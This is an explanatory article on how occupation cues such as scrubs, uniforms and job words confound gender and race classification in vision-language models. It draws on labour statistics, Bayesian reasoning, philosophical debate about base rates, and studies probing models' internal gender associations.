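# Occupation as a Confounder When AI Models Classify Gender and Race

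## What does it mean for occupation to confound the classification of gender or race?

Demographic classification means assigning a gender, race or similar category to a person based on an image, a text or both. AI models that do this can use the person's apparent job as evidence, as well as the person's own features. For example, a model might have to classify someone as a man or a woman from a photograph taken from behind, in which the person wears hospital scrubs and a cap over their hair. The scrubs suggest a nurse, though doctors wear them too, and about 87 percent of nurses in the United States are women. A model that answers "woman" on that basis will be right more often than not, but its answer relies on a fact about nurses in general and on very little about the person in the picture.

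Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, put four open models in roughly this position. Three of the four almost never named a gender when the request was simply to describe the worker, and all four guessed under a forced choice, meaning a question that requires one of the listed categories and does not allow "cannot tell". (Their guesses did not always follow the labour statistics.)

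The scrubs in the photograph are an occupation cue, which is anything in the input that indicates a job, such as a profession word, clothing, a tool, or a workplace. If the person turned around, the model would also have direct evidence, meaning features such as the face that an observer would use without knowing the job. Most real inputs contain both, so we cannot tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

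### Categories, models and the reasons for classifying

The gender or race being classified is usually the one an observer assigns from appearance, which may differ from the person's own identity. For *FACET*, a benchmark of 32,000 photographs built at Meta, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) had annotators record "perceived gender presentation" because, they argued, nobody can determine gender from an image alone. They left out race because they do not regard it as visually salient and because misclassification can distress people. They recorded skin tone but warned against using it as a stand-in for race. Older datasets are less careful. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity portraits, has a label "Male" but little documentation of who assigned it or how they settled doubtful cases, so *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) treats the label as a perceived category.

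Researchers can instead ask people to describe themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who reported their own pronouns and ancestry. Judged against those self-reports, OpenAI's CLIP model often misgendered people with unconventional hairstyles, such as long-haired people who use "he". This finding is about hair rather than jobs, but it shows why the choice of label matters, because a stranger labelling the same photographs might have made the same mistake, and the model would then have been scored as correct.

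Most of the models in question are vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. Contrastive VLMs, such as CLIP, place images and texts in one shared space (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*) and score how well an image and a text match. To classify an image, an evaluator writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a woman", "a photo of a man") and takes the one with the highest score. This forces a choice between the categories unless the evaluator adds a neutral caption. Generative VLMs, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, answer questions about an image in words, so they can decline to answer. Evaluators either read the reply or compare the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "his" and "her".

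Fairness researchers classify strangers by gender and race for at least two reasons. They need to know who belongs to which group to compare a model's accuracy across groups, and they want to count who appears in the pictures that image generators produce, where the figures have no self-reported pronouns. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for 3,710 words, including occupations, and had a generative VLM label each figure male or female. Human labelling is hardly practical at that scale, and any biases in the labelling model carry over into the count.

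### Two problems under one name

"Confounding" covers two different problems here, and a test can suffer from either one alone.

The first is a fault in the model called a shortcut, which is reliance on a cue that is correlated with the answer but is not what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test set contains 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are mechanics, and 100 men, of whom 80 are mechanics and 20 are nurses. A model that ignores the people and answers "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every mechanic gets 80 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men right. An evaluator who compares the two groups finds a respectable score and no gap. But the model gets every stereotype-congruent person right and every stereotype-incongruent person, meaning someone whose gender is not the one commonly associated with the job shown, wrong.

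The other problem is a confounded comparison, in which the evaluator compares groups that also differ in something else that affects the result, here occupation. Suppose now that the model judges gender only from faces and uses no stereotype, but the firefighters in the test set wear breathing masks. The model identifies gender correctly for 70 percent of firefighters and 95 percent of teachers, with no difference between men and women in either job. If 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are firefighters, and the rest are teachers, the model scores 75 percent on men and 90 percent on women. The evaluator then reports a 15-point gender gap that comes entirely from the difference in jobs.

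That gap appeared because job and gender were associated in the test set and the model's results depended on the job. If both groups had the same share of firefighters, say half, each would score 82.5 percent. The gap would also disappear if the jobs stayed as they were but the masks were removed, so that the model did equally well on firefighters and teachers. Even when both conditions hold, there may be no visible gap, as with the nurses and mechanics above, where the errors happen to fall equally on the two genders. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, by Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, gives a formal version of the argument for objects, backgrounds and colours.

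Real evaluations have the same problem, although the best-documented cases do not always involve jobs. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues found that person-detection models detected people with darker skin better in their own dataset and people with lighter skin better in FACET. They traced much of the difference to factors such as pose and how much of the body was visible. When they kept only images showing most of the body, the skin-tone differences were no longer statistically significant.

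### The causal graph

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Here, two paths run from a person's group (their gender or race) to the model's prediction. One goes through direct evidence, as when the model responds to the face. The other goes through an occupation cue. For example, gender influences which jobs people take and are offered, they wear scrubs or a hard hat for the job, and the model responds to the clothes. Hirota and colleagues use a graph with the same structure, but with objects, backgrounds and colours in place of the occupation cue.

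A model that takes the shortcut relies on the person's job to classify gender or race. A comparison is confounded when the evaluator measures the combined effect of the job and the direct evidence, then attributes all of it to the person's gender or race. The two effects are not always separate, because the job can also interfere with the direct evidence, as the firefighters' masks did.

Strictly speaking, a confounder is a common cause of the two things being compared. Hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, so anyone who overlooks the weather may conclude that ice cream causes drownings. Occupation usually does not fit this definition, because nobody's job makes them a woman or makes them Black. Instead, gender and race affect which jobs people hold, and those jobs affect the model's predictions, which makes occupation a mediator. Adjusting for a common cause removes an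 error from the estimate, but adjusting for a mediator changes the question from how the model treats men and women as they appear in the data to how it treats men and women in the same job. Both questions are reasonable, and they can have different answers.

Sometimes a person's gender or race has no causal effect on the job paired with them. An evaluator who collects pictures of nurses from an image search may get nearly all women because of how the search engine ranks its results, in which case the association comes from how the photographs were selected. An experimenter who adds the word "doctor" to a question about a random face sets the job independently of the person.

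Occupation is a confounder in the strict sense in one situation, when the answer key consists of perceived labels. The scrubs can then influence both the annotator who wrote the label and the model under test. This makes them a common cause of the label and the prediction, which may agree even when both are wrong about the person. Automatic labelling carries the same risk. Girrbach and colleagues checked their gender classifier against human annotators and found that it sometimes used context, particularly clothing, to assign a gender to people who were mostly hidden from view.

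Outside that situation, "confounding" means more loosely that the job's influence is mixed with the influence the test is meant to measure, and a single score cannot separate them.

### Where the job can enter

Occupation can most obviously confound gender classification through the prompt. VisoGender, a benchmark of photographs of people in 23 occupational settings, includes the person's job in its task. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) give the model a photograph and the beginning of a phrase, such as "The doctor and", then compare the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The photograph should determine the answer, but the word "doctor" could also influence it. They also placed worked examples in the prompt and found that examples showing only one gender generally pushed predictions towards that gender. They varied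 the gender of the people in these examples, so the result does not measure an effect of occupation.

Answer options can also name the occupation. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran VisoGender as a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the correct caption, for example "the doctor is chatting with his patient". The captions name the same profession whichever pronoun they use, but a model that has seen "doctor" more often with "his" than with "her" can prefer the "his" caption for its wording alone, whatever the photograph shows. To find out how much the images contributed, the researchers reran their benchmarks without them.

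Text that accompanies the picture, such as a caption, file name, tag or retrieved document, can also convey occupation. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, gave models a FACET photograph with a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the profession shown, and checked whether the pronouns in the output still matched the gender label. The introduction contained no information about the person's gender, but a changed pronoun could still have more than one cause, because a long passage on any subject also draws the model's attention away from the image.

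Clothing and setting are the hardest occupation cues to control. An evaluator can delete a profession word, but a uniform covers the body, and its cut or colour may indicate gender independently of the job. The objects and background in a workplace also have their own effects, so an experiment that blurs a hospital ward changes more than the occupation cue.

Unlike all of these, training data act before the test begins, when a model first learns to associate a job with a group. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and counted how often words for social categories, including occupations, appeared with pictures of women and with pictures of men. A linear fit from those counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias across categories, both in CLIP models trained on the dataset and in Stable Diffusion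 models trained on similar data. The fit is a correlation and covers many words that are not jobs, but it suggests that much of what such models associate with a profession comes directly from who is pictured alongside the word.

### The reverse task

A larger and more familiar body of work tests the reverse, whether models guess a person's job from gender or race. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), language models predicted occupations from short biographies in which the researchers changed only the first name. The models were more often right when the perceived gender of the name matched the stereotype for the job. Researchers also test this with images, by asking a VLM what the person in a photograph does for a living. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), the small model Qwen-2.5-VL-3B cited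 a smile as a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker.

Results of this kind show that a model associates jobs with groups, but not that it uses the job to classify the group. The strength of the evidence can differ greatly between the two directions. Most American nurses are women, but most American women are not nurses, so "nurse" is strong evidence for "woman" while "woman" is weak evidence for "nurse". The images may also differ between the two tasks, with a clear face visible in one and only a uniform in the other. The same caution applies to association scores from contrastive models. Konavoor and colleagues measured how close 220 face photographs lay to 150 phrases about occupations and activities in embedding space, where closeness is the same in both directions. To classify the gender of a man in scrubs, CLIP would compare how well the captions "man" and "woman"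 match his photograph, which their measure does not test.

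## How much does a job reveal about a person's gender or race, and is it a mistake to use it?

In the United States, a person's job is often a good guide to their gender and usually a weaker guide to their race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the shares each year from a household survey, the Current Population Survey, in a table called *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. These are some of its averages for 2025, in percent:

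| Occupation | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 47.1 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| Construction laborers | 4.7 | 86.4 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 55.2 |
| Firefighters | 5.1 | 85.9 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| Software developers | 20.3 | 51.9 | 5.4 | 39.8 | 6.1 |
| Lawyers | 42.9 | 85.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| Manicurists and pedicurists | 85.2 | 25.1 | 5.1 | 67.5 | 14.5 |
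| Nursing assistants | 86.9 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | 70.6 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 6.9 | 18.7 |

The Hispanic column overlaps with the race columns because Hispanic people may be of any race. The Bureau gives no shares for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, and the 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. Race as reported in the survey also differs from perceived race, so the race columns only approximate what a classifier would encounter.

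### Why most jobs reveal more about gender

One way to measure what a job reveals about gender or race is to see how much knowing it improves a guess. Guessing "man" for every US worker is right 52.9 percent of the time. Guessing the majority gender in each of the Bureau's 22 broad occupational groups, such as construction or healthcare support, raises that to about 69 percent. Knowing the group doesn't improve guesses about race, because White workers are the majority in all 22. The best guess is always "White", which is right 75.7 percent of the time.

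A job reveals more about gender than race partly because women make up nearly half the workforce, while a large majority of workers are white. Even a moderate imbalance within a job can therefore change the best guess about gender, but white workers remain the largest of the three race groups in every occupation with published shares except manicurists and pedicurists. Jobs also separate men and women more sharply than they separate racial groups. Only 1.8 percent of car mechanics are women, compared with 91.9 percent of general secretaries, while the Black share does not exceed 43.5 percent in any listed occupation.

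A job can provide information about a person's race without changing which race is most likely. Nearly 40 percent of software developers are Asian, more than five times the Asian share of the whole workforce. A classifier that learned this association would label more developers Asian when their faces were unclear.

### Combining the job with direct evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that results from combining the job with what the picture shows. In its odds form, it is:

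odds of "woman" given the job and the picture = odds of "woman" given the job × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing these features in a woman divided by the probability of seeing them in a man. For construction laborers, the odds of "woman" given the job are 4.7 to 95.3, or about 0.049. Suppose the worker's face is in clear view and the likelihood ratio is 100. The odds rise to about 4.9, a probability of 83 percent. If the worker is far away and the ratio is only 3, the odds are about 0.15, a probability of 13 percent.

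With even starting odds, the same evidence would have given "woman" a probability of 99 percent when the face is clear and 75 percent when it is not. Taking the job into account lowers these by 16 and 62 points, so the job matters most when the person is hard to see. For a construction laborer, "woman" becomes the more likely answer only when direct evidence favours it by more than about 20 to 1.

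The same job changes the estimate of a worker's race less than the estimate of their gender. If the evidence is three times as likely for a Black worker as for one who isn't Black, the probability that the worker is Black is 30 percent for someone from the workforce as a whole and 19 percent for a construction laborer.

The likelihood ratio has to compare women and men in the same job. Heavy boots are more common among men than women in general, but nearly everyone on a building site wears them, so there they add almost no information about gender beyond the job itself. A model that uses the boots as evidence for "man" and also applies the 4.7 percent figure counts the job twice.

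Real models need not follow this formula, and those that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested often guessed "male" even for jobs that mostly women do.

### How models learn these associations

A VLM learns about jobs mainly from pictures and their accompanying text, and the proportions in that data can differ from those in the workforce. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42 percent of the people they detected as male and 35 percent as female. Only 17 percent of the images with people showed both men and women, so when a caption contains "nurse", the model can usually connect the word with only one gender.

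They established the link between such pairings and model bias only for gender. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Even the gender result needs some caution, because their classifier sometimes relied on clothing, so the job may already have influenced some of the labels.

Online images can exaggerate the proportions in the workforce. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories in August 2020, and had three people label the gender of each face. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across the 685 occupations they could match with Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2019, the average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the images, a fairly small shift from about 54 to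 57.5 percent men. The contrast with text was broader, as categories that leaned female or male in news articles both tended to have stronger gender associations in images. The study used search results rather than a training set, but VLMs also learn from images collected from the web.

Models can exaggerate the associations further. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, then compared them with Bureau figures for 2023. The models mostly gave each occupation a single gender. On average, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. Nearly all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic, compared with about half of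 maids and housekeeping cleaners in the Bureau's 2025 figures.

A model may not use the same proportions when it classifies a person as when it writes a profile. If it did, and it assumed that 1 percent of construction laborers are women instead of 4.7 percent, the 100-to-1 evidence from a clear face would give a probability of only 50 percent that the person is a woman.

### The argument for using base rates

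A base rate is the share of a group in a given population, such as women among nurses. The argument that a classifier should use it can be set out as follows:

1. Most people who do this job belong to one group. For example, 87.3 percent of American registered nurses are women.
2. The person in the photograph does this job and comes from the same population.
3. A rational estimate uses all the relevant evidence, and the base rate is relevant.
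4. The estimate should therefore start from the base rate and move according to the direct evidence.
5. A classifier should give the most probable category, so it should call a nurse a woman when the direct evidence is weak.

*Inductive reasoning involving social kinds*, a philosophical work that compares racial profiling with affirmative action, describes a similar structure in the usual defence of policies based on statistics. The defence starts with an observed pattern, extends it to unobserved cases, and then adds a judgement about what should be done. Someone can accept the pattern and still reject the later steps.

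Using a person's job to classify their gender can raise a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model classifies construction laborers, with a clear view of 60 percent of them and a poor view of the rest. Visible features indicate the correct gender 99 percent of the time in clear views and 75 percent of the time in poor ones, where the evidence is therefore 3 to 1. A model that uses only these features classifies about 89 percent of both women and men correctly. A model that also uses the fact that 4.7 percent of these laborers are women never answers "woman" in a poor view, because evidence of 3 to 1 cannot outweigh odds of about 20 to 1 that the laborer is a man. It classifies 59 percent of the women and 99 percent of the men correctly. Because almost all American construction laborers are men, its overall accuracy for them is about 98 percent, compared with 89 percent for the model that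 ignores the job.

### Which population, and whose errors

The advantage disappears when the population changes. Suppose an evaluator tests both models on a benchmark with equal numbers of male and female construction laborers. The model that ignores the job still scores 89 percent, but the one that uses the labour-force share falls to 79 percent. Bayes' rule does not support the second model, because the correct base rate for this benchmark is 50 percent. Using the 4.7 percent figure assumes that the people in the photographs are a representative sample of American construction laborers.

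That assumption can fail even when no one has deliberately balanced the photographs. They may come from another country or an earlier decade, or from a search engine whose results differ from the workforce, as Guilbeault and colleagues found. Photographers may also choose to picture a different mix of men and women doing a job than the mix who hold it.

Even when the base rate matches the people being classified, the errors fall unequally on women and men. In the construction example, the model that uses the base rate misclassifies 41 percent of the women and fewer than 1 percent of the men. Another equally poor photograph of a misclassified woman will not help, because the model will again answer "man". Its high overall accuracy depends on women being rare in the job, which also makes errors about them easy to overlook.

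Another problem arises when a model must turn a probability into a label. It may be reasonable to estimate that a nurse who cannot be seen clearly is 87 percent likely to be a woman. But if the model labels every such nurse a woman, a count of the labels will include no men, although about one in eight nurses is a man. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also recording the probabilities or by allowing the model to answer "cannot tell".

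### John Hope Franklin at the Cosmos Club

Philosophers have debated a similar inference about people. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, discusses the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner in 1995 at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. It was the night before he was due to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. In the version that Bolinger (2020) discusses, all the other Black men in the club were uniformed attendants, so the woman's guess had a strong statistical basis, even though it was wrong and insulting.

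She inferred a job from race. A classifier that relies on scrubs makes the reverse inference, but both apply a fact about a group to an individual who may be an exception.

Gendler argued that people who live in a society structured by racial categories they reject either fail to take in some base-rate information, and so know less, or take it in and have to work to control the associations that follow. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Johnson King and Babic disagree with her "sad conclusion" that such a society appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

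*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people can avoid the problems Gendler describes, because they do not activate all the information they have encoded and can arrange their surroundings so that biasing associations stay inactive. This argument also applies well to classifiers. A model may have learned that most nurses are women, but an evaluator can show it a face without the scrubs, so that nothing in the picture triggers what it has learned.

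Other philosophers question whether high probability is enough to justify a belief. Bolinger describes cases in which it seems wrong to believe something even though the evidence makes it very probable. One explanation is moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong someone. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, considers the belief "that woman is probably an administrative assistant", held because most women at a firm have that job. Evidentialists hold that only evidence and truth determine whether such a belief is justified, so in their view it doesn't need more evidence just because it might wrong the woman.

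This dispute matters when deciding whether a deployed system should infer people's gender or race from their jobs. An evaluator can often leave it unresolved, because a test of visual recognition has a narrower purpose.

### What a recognition test measures

Guessing a nurse's gender from their scrubs may be rational, but a correct guess doesn't show an evaluator how well the model recognises gender visually. An optician has the same problem when a patient has memorised the bottom line of an eye chart, because the patient can get every letter right without being able to see it.

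If the goal is to predict the gender of American nurses from poor photographs as accurately as possible, the model should use the fact that most of them are women. But it is a mistake to treat a good score on that task as evidence that the model can recognize gender visually. A hospital that made this mistake might expect the model to work equally well for all its staff, then find that it misgendered male nurses whenever their faces were hard to see.

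## Do models guess gender from the workplace when they cannot see the person clearly?

VLMs have little need to guess gender from the workplace when the person is clearly visible. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models on whether the person in each of 204,671 photographs was male or female. Every model agreed with the human labels more than 94 percent of the time.

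Some of those people were at work, so their clothes could have helped the models. The researchers also assembled 5,000 photographs, using another model to filter out any that showed a recognisable job. Every family of models still averaged at least 95 percent on these. An automatic filter will miss some occupation cues, but the models clearly did not depend on them. But most of the photographs showed gender plainly, so we can infer little from this result about people who are hard to see.

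### Accuracy gaps on VisoGender

Earlier models did worse, particularly when a photograph showed two people. In *VISOGENDER*, Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) balanced 690 photographs so that each job has as many perceived men as perceived women. A model that chose "his" or "her" from the job alone would therefore get half of the photographs right.

When the worker was alone, CLIP and the captioning model BLIP-2 each chose the right pronoun 92 percent of the time, so they must have used more than the job. Both were more accurate for women, CLIP by 14 percentage points and BLIP-2 by 9. When the photograph also showed someone of the other gender, such as a male patient beside a female doctor, accuracy fell to 36 percent for CLIP and 60 percent for BLIP-2. CLIP's gap in favor of women grew to 35 points, while BLIP-2 became 9 points more accurate for men.

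Hall and colleagues also compared the accuracy gap between men and women in each job with US labour statistics. BLIP-2 tended to be more accurate for men in jobs that mostly men do, such as engineering, and more accurate for women in jobs that mostly women do. We would expect this pattern from a model that uses the job to guess gender. CLIP's gaps did not follow it.

A model may choose the wrong pronoun for a worker in a two-person photograph because it has picked out the other person, not because of the worker's job. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues tested this in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities* (2024) by adding the worker's position to the caption, as in "the doctor on the left". This reduced CLIP's gap in favour of women from 37 points to 20. Drawing a red circle around the worker instead reduced it to 33. They concluded that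 earlier tests had probably overestimated CLIP's gender bias.

The hint worked less well for BLIP-2, which went from a 28-point gap in favour of women to a 28-point gap in favour of men, while its overall accuracy fell from 61 to 56 percent. Darur and colleagues scored whole captions instead of the next word, which may be why their starting figure for BLIP-2 differs from the one above. Because adding three words to the caption can reverse the gap, its size is a poor measure of how much a model relies on occupation.

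Newer models vary widely on the same benchmark. When Xiang and colleagues ran VisoGender without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B had gender gaps in accuracy of less than 5 points. MiniCPM-o 2.6 was 28 points less accurate for women photographed alone, and Phi-3.5-vision was 13 points less accurate for men.

### Captions written from context

The worry that models guess a person's gender from the surroundings goes back to older captioning systems. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one on images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The training images showed about three men for every woman. The system gave the wrong gender for 34 percent of the women and 4 percent of the men.

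The surroundings influenced which gender the captioning model named. It used male words for 81 percent of the people it mentioned alongside motorcycles, compared with 40 percent in captions written by humans. It used female words for 64 percent of people with umbrellas, compared with 40 percent in the human captions.

But the system also had a general bias towards mentioning men. For photographs with kitchens, human captions mentioned about 95 women for every 100 men, while the system's captions mentioned only 59. When the researchers painted over the people in a flat colour, leaving only their outlines and surroundings, its captions mentioned men more than three times as often as women.

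Motorcycles, umbrellas and kitchens are not occupations, so these results show that context affects models' guesses but not that jobs do. Newer models also make few such errors when the person is visible. On photographs from the same collection, Xiang and colleagues found that error rates for men and women differed by no more than 2 points in all six models, although they counted captions that named no gender as correct.

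### Workers whose gender is hidden

In a study published in May 2026, Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested what models do when a picture shows almost no sign of the person's gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, and an annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender, leaving 60 pictures per occupation. The researchers then showed the remaining pictures to Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

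Each model received two prompts. The first was an open-ended request to describe what the person was doing. The two Qwen models and InternVL almost always gave gender-neutral answers, such as "the person is arranging flowers". LLaVA named a gender more often, usually male. It described 80 percent of the delivery drivers and 57 percent of the cleaners as men.

The second prompt forced a choice by asking, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows the percentage of "female" answers from each model, next to the percentage of women in each job, which the researchers took from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

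| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

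The job clearly affected the answers. None of the models called any firefighter female, and all four called most makeup artists female. But the models answered "female" far less often than women's share of the jobs would suggest. In the five occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers are women, women's average share is 10 percent, and the models answered "female" for an average of 5 percent of the pictures. In the seven where more than 70 percent are women, women's average share is 91 percent, but the models answered "female" for an average of only 35 percent.

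A model that guessed the majority gender in each job would have answered "female" for nine of the 15 occupations. The two Qwen models answered "female" most of the time for three occupations, InternVL for two and LLaVA for one. No model did so for a job that mostly men do. For most of the nine jobs that mostly women do, the male default, which is the tendency to answer "male" when the evidence is weak, outweighed the association between the job and women.

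All four models called pilots female more often than they called hairdressers female, so something other than the job also influenced the answers. Each occupation had its own pictures, with different clothes, poses and lighting, so the differences between rows are not due to occupation alone.

The researchers also asked Qwen2-VL to explain its reasoning before guessing. For one florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not specific to one gender, and answered "male". Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one shows that the model could produce the stereotype and still give the opposite answer. The study lists florists as 66 percent women, but this figure is doubtful. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, point out that the Bureau only publishes a share for occupations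 with at least 50,000 workers, and floral designers fall below that cut-off.

### Where the male default might come from

Gemini may have drawn figures that looked slightly male in ways the annotator missed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) makes this less likely. It found that Gemini's image generator mostly drew women when asked for "a person" or "a human being", while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men. But those prompts did not mention jobs or ask for hidden faces, so the finding does not rule out the possibility.

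Another possibility is that the models' training images included more men than women. Men seem to outnumber women in online images. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a VLM classified 67 percent of 1.2 million faces as male in Google Images results for nearly 40,000 English words.

An imbalance of that size is too small to explain the answers by itself. Even if a model wrongly applied it on top of the base rate for hairdressers, the model should still have answered "female". The odds that a hairdresser is a woman are 92 to 8, or 11.5. Dividing them by the roughly 2-to-1 imbalance toward male faces leaves odds of about 5.6, a probability of 85 percent.

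Marin-Llobet and colleagues also doubt that frequency fully explains the default. They compare it to the well-documented human habit of assuming that an unspecified person is male, but leave open what causes it in the models. Some image generators show a similar default. Kamali and colleagues gave Midjourney prompts that named 67 occupations without mentioning gender, and it drew a man for 55 and a woman for 11, including nurse, hairdresser and flight attendant.

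### Measuring the association inside the model

A model that answers "male" for a hairdresser may not associate hairdressers with women, or it may have that association without showing it in its answer. To distinguish these cases, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which measures whether the model's internal representation of a picture is closer to male or female words.

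A VLM divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It then passes these through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers, before it produces an answer. LALS can be calculated after any layer, as follows:

1. Make two equally long lists of words, one male ("man", "father", "he") and one female ("woman", "mother", "she"), and convert each word into numbers with the model's own text encoder.
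2. Take the numbers for one patch of the picture and convert them into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 words closest to the patch.
4. Subtract the number of male words from the number of female words and divide by 20. If 14 are female and 6 are male, the patch scores 0.4.
5. Average the scores of the 5 percent of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

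The score runs from −1 (entirely male) to 1 (entirely female). The researchers checked that it responds to visible people. A kitchen with nobody in it scored close to zero, and the score moved toward −1 when they added a man and toward 1 when they added a woman. When they shuffled the male and female labels on the words, 98 percent of the signal disappeared.

If the room alone were enough for a model to associate a picture with women, the empty kitchen should have scored above zero. It scored close to zero, as did the other nine pictures without people. This suggests that the association depends on there being a worker in the scene, though ten pictures are too few to settle it.

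For the hidden workers, the scores followed three patterns. Scores for firefighters and construction workers leaned male from the early layers onward. Scores for nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, most strongly about three-quarters of the way through the model. Scores for florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply near the end and sometimes became male. The models also mostly answered "male" for these three jobs. So the models associated hairdressers with women, but the association had largely faded by the time they answered.

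The fall happened in only one direction, as no job that leaned male in the middle layers produced mostly "female" answers. Among jobs done mostly by women, cleaners were an exception because the models also leaned male for them internally. The general pattern appeared in all four models, though in LLaVA the female scores fell towards zero without becoming male.

### Testing what causes the signal

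Clothing colour had a large effect on the gender scores. The researchers took pictures of construction workers and nurses and changed only the colour of the hat or scrubs. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat cut the construction workers' male score by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue ones. A test that compares nurses in pale scrubs with firefighters in dark gear may therefore partly measure the effect of colour rather than occupation.

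Developers often train a model further so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive answers, and this extra training could have taught the models to suppress the female association. To test this, the researchers compared the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had not had the extra training. The late fall appeared in both but was milder in the base version, so the extra training seems to have strengthened a pattern that already existed.

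The researchers also gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations as text alone. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female score rose in the late layers instead of falling as it had with images. The researchers conclude that the bias originates in the part of the model that processes images. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the fall happens in later layers that handle both images and text. The comparison does show that the model treats a picture of a florist differently from the word "florist".

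To test whether the internal association affects the answer, the researchers altered Qwen2-VL while it was running. They calculated the direction that separates female words from male ones and removed it from the image patches at layer 16, where the female score peaks. With 20 pictures per job, "female" answers fell from 65 to 30 percent for nurses, from 60 to 40 percent for preschool teachers and from 45 to 30 percent for pilots, and stayed at zero for firefighters.

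In the opposite experiment, they used pictures of visible men and women to calculate a female direction, then added it to the middle layers for three jobs that usually got the answer "male". "Female" answers rose from about 22 percent to 100 percent in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97 percent in LLaVA. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The two experiments are good evidence that the association in the middle layers influences the answer, but they do not identify which part of the model later weakens that association.

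### Real photographs and stronger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated pictures. The researchers repeated part of the work on real photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was unclear, but used only ten of each. For construction workers, the scores varied across the layers much as they had for the generated pictures (correlation 0.90). For nurses, the correlation was 0.64, which was not statistically significant, and the "nurse" photographs included some doctors. The check therefore supports the result for construction workers, whom the models call male anyway, but leaves it uncertain for the more interesting case of nurses.

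The study also treats gender as binary and covers four fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on workers whose gender is hidden.

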